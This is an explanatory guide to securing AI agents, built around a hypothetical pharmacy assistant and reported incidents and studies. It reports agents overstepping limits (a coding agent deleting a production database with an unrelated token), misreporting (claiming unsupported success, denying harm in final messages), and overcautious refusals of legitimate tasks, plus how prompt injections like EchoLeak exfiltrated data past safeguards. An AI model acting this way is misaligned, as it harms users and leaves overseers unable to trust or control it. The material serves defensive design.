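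*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attacks began around 17 April and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool that day. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the number of stolen accounts may be lower, because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners.

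Whittaker describes hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. The distinction matters little for the design, because the recovery system could reset any account and no code first compared the requester's email address with the one on the account. Meta plans to add this check before it relaunches the tool.

The pharmacy's assistant can offer to send a reset link, but code must choose the destination from the contact details on file. A customer whose details are all out of date needs a separate identity check by staff.

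### Employees' assistants

Companies tend to trust employees more than customers, and their internal assistants often have wider access. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, also presented at DEF CON 34, describes a month of authorised attacks on two assistants in daily use on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One helped with IT and security, and the other helped software developers.

The assistants acted with the permissions of over-privileged service accounts, not those of the employee who asked. In threads with several participants, an assistant confused their identities and leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. The server should therefore verify the sender's identity for every message and limit the reply to what everyone in the thread may see. Beede also got an assistant to reveal parts of a service account's credentials and to post a convincing phishing message in a channel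 that all staff could read. Employees would have had good reason to trust the message because it came from the company's own assistant.

Access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after a user had disconnected it. The six agencies describe a similar danger in an invented example, in which a customer support agent relies on permission decisions saved when it started. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can then reach account functions that should require a new check each time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt any task already under way. Otherwise a long-running agent could keep using access that its user believes is gone.

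Individual tokens do not solve the problem if they permit too much. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a publicly accessible assistant at a large organisation. Its server was running in debug mode, a setting that shows programmers internal details when something goes wrong. An error page revealed the administrator's password to anyone who triggered it. The administrator's pages showed every conversation and the live access tokens of individual users. One such token gave access to the profile of anyone in the company's directory, which contained millions of accounts.

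The token belonged to one person, as delegated identity requires, but its scope covered everybody. Anyone who held the token could use it, and the application stored it in readable form. Rehme and colleagues, who work for the security firm SRLabs, stress that none of the flaws was new or specific to AI. The organisation has since fixed them. This is a single case, but no safeguard inside the conversation would have stopped the researchers, because they never needed to talk to the assistant.

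### A rule for each flaw

The pharmacy's developers can turn these cases into requirements that they check before release.

| Flaw | Rule | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant trusts a sender, caller or claim | Code verifies identity | An email about an order gets a login link and no order details |
| Two programs read an identifier differently | Code normalises identifiers once | After login, every program uses Anna's account number instead of her email address |
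| Attempt limits differ between channels | Each account has one counter | Five wrong codes block address changes in chat and by telephone |
| A customer invents an earlier approval | Approvals exist only as database records | Refund code looks up the order and the approved amount |
| User comments count as policy | The index accepts only pages that staff publish | Product reviews stay out of the help pages |
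| A tool can reach any account | The model never supplies the account number | The model chooses among Anna's open parcels |
| A stranger redirects a reset link or parcel | Sensitive changes need a fresh check through details already on file | Changing Anna's phone number requires a code sent to the old one |
| Access is too broad or lasts too long | Tokens cover one job, expire quickly and stop working when the user withdraws access | An address token cannot issue a refund |
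| A public page reveals passwords or tokens | Debug mode stays off on public servers, and secrets stay out of error and administration pages | The release check includes deliberately causing an error |

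## Limiting what an agent's tools can do

An access token that covers one job on one account keeps a pharmacy's AI assistant away from other customers' orders, but the assistant can still do that job wrongly, for instance by refunding a parcel that arrived. Such accidents can happen without an attacker. Many of the documented ones involve coding agents, which write and run software for developers and often have very general tools.

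### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

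The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test copy of the system, it encountered a credential that did not match. It looked for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete the database.

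The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke the rules, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question. His main recommendation, which does not depend on the confession, is that the software that receives an agent's requests should enforce the limits, because the model can fail to follow a system prompt.

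Railway's account differs from Crane's in places. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that it recovered all the data. Crane believed that Railway offered no narrower tokens. According to Abdelwahab, it did, but the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Railway kept backups at another site, although the deletion made backups look unavailable.

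Both accounts describe the most important flaw. Customers had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on Railway's website, but no time to undo a deletion that a program requested directly. The flaw also affected a customer other than PocketOS, who asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (Railway, 2026) for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs.

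Reports of such accidents can be wrong. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Priestley (2026) explains in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The editors still had the raw footage but had to re-edit the season.

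### What 547 incident reports show

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures that occurred during ordinary work.

The researchers rated 150 of the failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took extensive manual work to repair. Together these make up 60% of the total. In 170 cases the user lost data. The most common problem, in 221 cases, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In another case, a developer asked an agent to set up a database for a small dataset, and the agent chose an expensive business version without warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

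Like the counts in the Agent Incident Registry, these figures are not failure rates. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy edit, so the 60% probably overstates how severe a typical failure is. More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup, but developers may use agents most for those jobs. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise describe their task figures as concentrations among reports, not comparisons of risk.

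The reports include 189 cases in which the agent claimed success without support, forged evidence of it or presented flawed work as sound. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore want tools to tie each claim to a record of what happened. The pharmacy's developers could easily overlook this problem. When their assistant tells Anna that her refund is on its way, the message should come from code that has received the payment provider's confirmation.

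### Rebuilding reported accidents

Incident reports describe what went wrong but seldom prove the cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the causes by recreating incidents in simulations with a system called ROGUE-AI.

The study began with 253 reports published between January 2025 and October 2026. Each was checked against its most detailed source; 168 were confirmed as recorded, 76 were corrected, two (including the Swedish deletion) conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Excluding cases in which the agent made no harmful choice, or which needed special model training to reproduce, left 199 incidents. The study replicated 96 of these, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications.

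Each replication has a twin that lacks only the suspected cause. For the Replit database deletion, for example, one version has a software test that erases and rebuilds a table in the live database. In the twin, the same test uses a temporary database. An agent that runs the test to check its work does harm only in the first version. The researchers ran each model several times in both and compared

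P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

Ordinary code checked the files, database rows, payments and messages at the end of each session to determine whether harm had occurred. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, so the hazard explains nearly all of the harm.

The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present. The last column covers prompt injection and similar cases.

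| Model | All replications | No attacker | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% |

Every model did more harm without an attacker than with injected instructions. Likewise, of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 incidents), and taking a high-impact step without a check that a human process would have required (21).

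The models did harm most often, in 49% to 73% of sessions, when a tool or software package was malicious or had changed after somebody approved it.

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced harm in 89% of their 108 replications of reported incidents, but the five models in the main runs caused harm in only 57. Another 39 replications produced harm later, 23 of them with older or weaker models and the rest after the researchers gave the agent more turns or corrected details of the simulation. The 89% is therefore better evidence that the reported incidents can happen than of how current models behave. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set.

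The simulations are also simpler than real products. When the researchers ran ten of the destructive replications in two commercial coding agents, each agent caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in one scenario where the agent copied empty placeholders for files and then deleted the folder. Only 5 of the 199 incidents came from customer-facing agents, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the pharmacy's assistant would make a mistake, though the causes of the incidents are more likely to apply to it.

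### Which defences worked

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some defences, they added a variant in which the same harmful action took a different form. This table combines the results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
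| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where the data in an action came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The table's rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little. Checks on tool calls were much less effective when they relied on matching the text of an action. One check, for example, scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed balances in an attachment. A spending cap is harder to get around, because a £500 payment exceeds a £50 limit however the request describes it.

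Confirmation did well partly because the simulated user approved only what the task required and never got tired or distracted. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defence (94 of 234), and finished 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it. However, the tasks with and without confirmation differed, so these counts do not establish how confirmation affects task completion.

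The researchers also tested adding a warning after every tool result, using the replications in which each model had gone wrong most often. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, such as the loss of the live database, reduced the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the others. With a neutral note of the same length, the rate stayed at 83% or higher. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% to 80%.

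A team can write such a warning only for a hazard it knows about, and if it knows that its tests erase the live database, it should give the tests a separate database. Warnings are more useful for hazards that cannot be removed. The pharmacy's order look-up could show that Anna has already received £20 for this parcel and that a full refund would pay her twice. The refund code should still enforce the limit, because 62% is a lot of remaining harm.

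### Designing the tools

Most of the damage in these cases depended on what the agent's tools and credentials allowed. A developer can reduce that damage by restricting both before writing the system prompt.

Replacing general tools with narrow ones usually brings the biggest improvement. If the pharmacy's assistant could send any request to the payment provider, it could issue refunds, but perhaps also change the pharmacy's bank details or cancel subscriptions. A function that can only refund an order prevents those other actions. Telling the agent not to take them is a much weaker protection. In one of the ROGUE-AI experiments, half of the agents lacked a key they needed and could reach a shared message board. A rule forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board anyway.

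Code should then set as many of the function's values as it can. In the previous section, code supplied the account and limited the choice of parcels. For a refund, it can also calculate the amount from what Anna paid, minus earlier refunds, and send the money only to the card she used. The model then chooses an order and a reason from a list. This prevents mistakes like that of an agent that confused units and transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency instead of a small sum. None of the five models repeated that mistake in the main runs, but a small older model did. When code sets the amount, the pharmacy is protected from this kind of mistake whichever model it uses.

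A test environment needs its own database, credentials, and payment account with imaginary money. Giving the test and live environments different names is not enough if the agent can find a token for the live one, as it could at PocketOS. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use. A developer can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to read a live record, which should fail.

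Important actions should also be reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay gives users time to undo a deletion. Its website also collects proposed changes and shows them together before any takes effect. The pharmacy could hold refunds until the next morning so that staff can cancel mistaken ones. If the assistant closes an account, code can hide the record first and erase it later. The time before erasure must be fixed, because the GDPR's limit on storing personal data also covers hidden records.

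When an action cannot be undone, a backup may be the only way to recover the data, so it should be kept in a separate account where neither the agent nor the application can delete it. Crane also wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they can restore data, because Railway could not tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. The pharmacy should practise restoring its backups. TV4's failed backup would have been just as damaging if an agent had caused the deletion.

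### How much a refund cap protects

Suppose code limits each refund to £50 and allows 200 refunds a day. Whatever goes wrong in the model, the most the pharmacy can lose in a day is

£50 × 200 = £10,000.

This calculation depends on several details of the code, but it doesn't require an estimate of how often the model fails or how clever an attacker is.

The count must cover every channel and every copy of the program. If two copies process refunds at the same moment and both read a count of 199, the pharmacy will pay 201 refunds. The database should therefore check and increase the count in a single step. The count should also cover the last 24 hours, not the calendar day. If it resets at midnight, a fault could pay out £10,000 just before and another £10,000 just after.

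Splitting a large refund into smaller ones can also get round a cap. Four refunds of £50 add up to £200, so the code needs a limit for each order as well as each call. Overpayment can also happen by accident. If the payment provider issues a refund but its reply gets lost, the model may send the request again. The code should attach the same reference number to both requests so that the provider pays only once.

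A maximum loss of £10,000 a day may still be far too high. If the pharmacy normally issues 60 refunds a day averaging £18, or £1,080 in total, also capping the daily total at £2,000 would reduce the worst case by 80% and leave room for a busy day. If nobody noticed the problem over a three-day weekend, the maximum loss would be £6,000 instead of £30,000. An alert at, say, £1,500 could prompt someone to investigate sooner.

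Limiting each customer's refunds helps against deliberate abuse. Without this limit, one person could use up the new daily limit and block refunds for everyone else that day. With a limit of £100 a month per customer, somebody would need at least 20 accounts to do that. When a customer reaches a limit, the assistant should pass the request to staff, because an honest customer can have more than one parcel go missing.

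Models do not reliably reject absurd amounts. In simulations reported in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models requested a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have declined. The transfer failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

Caps work less well when the harm is not financial. A limit of one address change a day still allows a stranger to receive one patient's medicine. For such actions, the pharmacy needs a reliable check on each request, and sometimes a person has to do the checking.

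### When a person should approve

Human approval is worth the delay when a mistake would be seriously harmful and hard to reverse, and a person can judge something that code cannot. For example, code can check whether a refund exceeds the price of an order, but an employee is better placed to judge whether a photograph shows a damaged parcel.

Human approval is likely to become useless if an agent asks for it too often. Suppose an agent proposes 60 refunds a day and one in 300 is wrong. An employee who reviews them all will see a wrong one about every five days, and most people would start approving them without reading. If code settles the routine cases and sends the employee only the tenth that are large or unusual, the employee has six a day to review and more reason to look closely.

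The approver needs to see the order, the amount, the card that will receive the money, the courier's delivery record and any earlier refunds, all taken from the pharmacy's own systems. The model's summary can appear next to these facts but should not replace them. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. An approver who sees only such a message could miss the problem.

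An approval should cover one exact action and expire soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a tool changes after somebody approves it. When the approval was tied only to the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it was tied to a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the tool's description, no harm followed in any of 16 sessions. The pharmacy can similarly tie each refund approval to the amount and order number, so that changing either one cancels the approval. The refund code should accept only approvals stored as database records, as with the forged approvals in customer emails.

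Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the name of the volume, but this would not work if the agent could type it too. His other suggestions, such as a text message or an email, are better as long as the agent cannot read them.

Who approves an action also matters. Anna can confirm a new delivery address, because she knows where she lives and would suffer from a mistake. The pharmacy, not Anna, should approve any refund to her.

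| Action | Limit in code | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only the customer's own orders | None |
| Refund up to £50 for a parcel the courier has recorded as lost | One refund per order, to the original card | None; staff can cancel until the next morning |
| Larger or repeated refund | The amount paid, to the original card | Staff |
| Change an address before dispatch | Only the customer's open parcels | The customer, with a code sent to the phone number on file |
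| Change an address for a medicine that is dangerous in the wrong hands | The assistant can only submit a request | A pharmacist, after the customer confirms |
| Delete many records | The assistant has no tool for this | Not applicable |

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action should not happen. A customer waiting for a refund will find this annoying, but the assistant can at least tell them when staff will decide.

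### Agents that stop when unsure

Approval would be less of a burden if agents recognised risky requests and stopped. Developers can instruct agents to do this, and two studies measured how well such instructions work.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as banking apps and smart locks. The instructions for each task were harmless but left out something important. One system prompt told the agent it could quit, and another told it that it must quit if it lacked information or could not rule out harm. A separate model scored the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

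Allowing the agent to quit improved its safety score by 0.17 on average. Requiring it to quit in doubtful cases improved safety by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, yet its helpfulness hardly changed, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22.

That small loss of helpfulness is a poor estimate of what a company's agent would lose. The researchers chose tasks with missing information and a simulator that made mistakes more likely, so the agents were doing badly before anyone told them to quit. Claude 4 Sonnet started with a helpfulness score of only 1.05 out of 3. In the pharmacy, where most requests are clear, an assistant that gave up on 72% of them would be useless. The drop varied by model, and GPT-4o lost 0.31 points. These models are now old, but the study shows that clearly instructing an agent when to stop works better than just allowing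 it to stop.

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake by writing 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one change. The agent should complete one and should decline the other or ask a question, for example because a detail is missing or two records disagree. An agent that always acts or always refuses can't get both tasks in a pair right.

Across 17 models, agents were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Claude was right on more of the tasks it should have declined (79.0% versus 65.4%) but fewer of those it should have done (76.5% versus 90.5%).

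Suppose the pharmacy receives 1,000 requests a day and should decline 20 of them. At the benchmark's rates, Claude Opus 4.7 would miss about 4 of the 20, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 7. But Claude Opus 4.7 would also fail on 230 of the 980 legitimate requests, against 93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Claude Opus 4.7, the pharmacy would therefore avoid about three wrong actions but leave about 137 more legitimate requests unfinished. The real numbers should be smaller, because the benchmark's tasks are harder than asking about a parcel and not every failure was an unnecessary refusal. But when harmful requests are rare, an agent that needlessly stops on even a small share of legitimate requests can fail many more customers than its caution protects.

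The agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved getting information. In 2.6% of the cases where they should have stopped, they acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models would have left a traveller without a flight because they cancelled the original one before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The developer can remove this risk by replacing the agent's separate cancelling and rebooking functions with one that reserves the new seat before giving up the old one. Similarly, the pharmacy's code for replacement parcels can set the medicine aside before cancelling the original order. If the medicine is out of stock, the original order stays in place and the assistant passes the request to staff with the reason.

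## Handling instructions hidden in outside text

Spending caps and approvals limit what an agent can do with its tools, but they do little to prevent data theft, because an assistant that only reads and answers can still reveal a patient's record. An outsider may be able to get that record without a login, by sending an email or a courier's note with a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

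### Three conditions for stealing data

An indirect prompt injection can steal data only when three conditions meet:

- The application can read private data.
- The model receives text that an outsider can write.
- The application has a channel out, which is any way of sending information to a place where the outsider can see it.

Removing any one of these three conditions blocks the theft. An assistant that reads only public help pages has no private data to steal. If no outside text enters the context, the outsider cannot give the model an instruction. If the assistant cannot send data to the outsider, the model may still follow the instruction and list Anna's medicines, but only Anna will see the list.

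Some of the ways data can leave the assistant are easy to overlook. An email tool is obvious, but a web search also sends the search terms to another company. A picture in a reply can also send data out if the customer's browser fetches it from another site, because the picture's web address can contain data. The pharmacy can prevent leaks through pictures by displaying the assistant's replies as plain text, with links only to fixed pages on its own site.

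An attacker can make an assistant take harmful actions if it reads outside text and has access to a tool. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about research shown at security conferences in August 2025, describes a demonstration on Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's sales software. The researchers submitted text through a public enquiry form. When an employee later asked Einstein about open enquiries, it replaced the email addresses in the customer records with one the researchers had chosen.

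This harm could occur without any private data leaving the system. The change then created a new way for data to leak, because the company's later emails to its customers would go to the attacker. The pharmacy therefore needs narrow tools and fresh identity checks even if it has closed every leak it knows about.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw that let a crafted email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how it worked. When an employee asked Copilot a question, an outsider's email could enter its context alongside internal files. Instructions in the email made the model put private details into the web address of a picture in its answer. The employee's app loaded the picture automatically, which sent the details out without the employee clicking anything.

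Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and each had a gap. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions did not flag the email. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed some ways of writing them. The app could load content only from approved sites, but one of them was a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from other sites.

The first gap is a failure of recognition, which nobody knows how to rule out. The other two are programming errors with ordinary fixes. A link filter should delete everything except forms known to be safe, and a list of approved sites should exclude any that forward requests. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the context. They mention reports that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, though Copilot may then miss relevant information.

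Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

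Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use. Whether it was first depends on what counts as such a case, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The earlier attack also began with an email and put private data in a web address, but the user had to click a link.

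A company may be unable to see its data being stolen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Limits on where an agent can send data therefore have to apply wherever the request starts.

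### The Copilot Studio demonstration

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents. One of Microsoft's published examples was a customer service agent by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent answered the public without an employee checking its replies. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that researchers from Zenity built a copy of this agent and connected it to a Salesforce test database. They got the copy to reveal its internal tools and private knowledge and to hand over complete customer records, though no real customer's data leaked.

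Here, unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker was also the user, so the agent could leak private data in its normal reply. The company could not remove those replies or the outside text, because the agent's job was to answer strangers. It could only limit the private data available to the agent, by using delegated identity to restrict access to the verified customer's own records.

Microsoft's fix was narrower. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the flaw as fixed, meaning that the researchers' injection no longer works, and records a reward of $8,000. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public agents remained open to similar injections, but that figure counts agents the researchers found on the internet, and neither account shows that they tested each one. Michael Bargury of Zenity told Mitchell that such hijacking is "not a vulnerability you can fix". That may be true of the model, but the agent's builder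 chose to give it access to every customer's record and could change that.

### Better recognition

Training a model to recognise injections is one way to reduce them. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated training examples with injected instructions in many parts of the context. They trained four small open models to reason in three steps before answering: list every instruction present, decide whether each conflicts with the system prompt, and follow only those that do not.

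On average, the trained models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to obtain private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful content. Chang and colleagues found no loss of usefulness. But their tests used seven established types of attack, and attackers who study a particular defence can do better. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed one combination of trained defences every time and 12 other defences with similar ease.

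Large commercial models improved quickly during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that used hidden instructions. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Because the setting and the number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model, developers should ask for results that match their planned application.

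The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

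These results are good, but some risk remains. If the true success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent tests would still show no successes about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹). If 2.0% of persistent attackers succeed, a pharmacy that faces 50 of them should expect one to succeed. Real attackers may do better or worse than Gray Swan's.

Separate filters are worse at detecting a false claim in an email than an obvious instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, on their paired business emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. They measured how often a filter would rank a random email with the claim above a random one without it. The filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59, while guessing would score 0.5. The test was demanding because the filters saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but it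 still shows that a filter cannot replace checking the claim.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it less likely to report them. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, neither the Llama model trained to resist injection nor the ordinary version obeyed any of the human-written injections. But when asked to report suspicious emails, the trained model flagged 54.6% of the injections, while the ordinary one flagged 89.8%.

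### Restricting what can follow

The other approach is to assume that hidden instructions will sometimes go unrecognized. The principle, as stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

Developers can limit the harm that instructions hidden in outside text can do. With a fixed plan, the agent chooses all its steps before it reads any outside text, so the text cannot add a step. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text but has no tools. Labels record where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and ordinary code checks them before every tool call. A list of allowed destinations limits where data can go, even if the other defenses fail.

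Microsoft's FIDES combines a quarantined model with labels and checks on destinations. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data are trusted, and the other lists who may read them. When the model produces text *z* from two inputs, *x* and *y*, the code works out the labels of *z*:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
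- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

The second rule, like the one for indexed summaries, gives access only to people who may read every source. The difference is that the labels now follow the information into whatever the model writes.

### A pharmacy email in FIDES

Suppose the pharmacy's support staff have an assistant that can read their shared inbox. An employee, Priya, asks it to check the newest email and send the warehouse a summary if the email reports a damaged parcel. The email reports a broken bottle, but it also contains a hidden instruction to send recent orders to an outside address.

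1. Priya's request enters the context, which the code labels as trusted.
2. The *planner*, the model that chooses tool calls, asks for the email. Anyone can write to the inbox, so the code labels the text untrusted. It also records that support and warehouse staff may read it. It stores the text under the name EMAIL-1 and shows the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether EMAIL-1 reports damage. The software allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
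4. The planner reads the answer, "yes". The answer depends on untrusted text, but one word from a list of two cannot contain an instruction, so the pharmacy's policy lets the planner continue.
5. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary. The code stores this as SUMMARY-1, labels it untrusted and again shows the planner only the name.
6. The planner requests a message to the warehouse containing SUMMARY-1. The code checks that no untrusted text, apart from the permitted yes or no, influenced the choice of tool or recipient. It also checks that the warehouse staff may read the summary. Then it inserts the text and sends the message.

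The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot look up orders or send anything. The instruction can still make that model write a false summary or answer "no" to the question about damage, so Priya's colleagues might overlook a broken bottle. Better recognition of hidden instructions helps with this problem, so there is good reason to use both approaches.

The planner can also read EMAIL-1 in full. The code then labels the whole context untrusted and blocks consequential actions from that point on.

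### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table gives the number of successful injections and the percentage of ordinary tasks that each design completed without an attack. All the designs used GPT-4o, and FIDES was not restricted to yes-or-no answers.

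| Design | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Outside text always hidden, with label checks | 0 | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

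With its checks on, FIDES stopped every injection, but average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Some of this loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are meant to block. GPT-4o also mixed up the names of stored texts. With o1, a stronger model though now an old one, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

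The zeros also need qualification. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. AgentDojo also counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected them and did not count them as real injections, for reasons such as the policy permitting the action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, and how much protection that gives depends on the policy.

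The pharmacy's model would probably lose less usefulness than the benchmark suggests, because it can process Anna's refund using her request and the pharmacy's records, without reading the courier's note.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the way such tests measure cost. They compare a restricted agent working alone with an unrestricted one, although many real agents stop to ask for approval before each consequential action. The researchers built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the rules and can plan around them. With GPT-5, they measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that each design finished without asking anyone:

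- an agent that needs approval for every consequential action: 35.1%
- the same agent with label checks, asking only when a check fails: 43.4%
- FIDES: 57.1%
- Prudentia: 72.7%

By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia finished 80.0% of tasks, compared with 72.3% for the agent without labels.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse an email once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten small jobs, this means one interruption instead of ten. But if Priya endorses an email without noticing its hidden instruction, the planner will treat that instruction as trusted text. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their experiments that people would stop malicious actions, and they left the design of the approval screen to future work. The screen should show Priya exactly the text that the model will receive.

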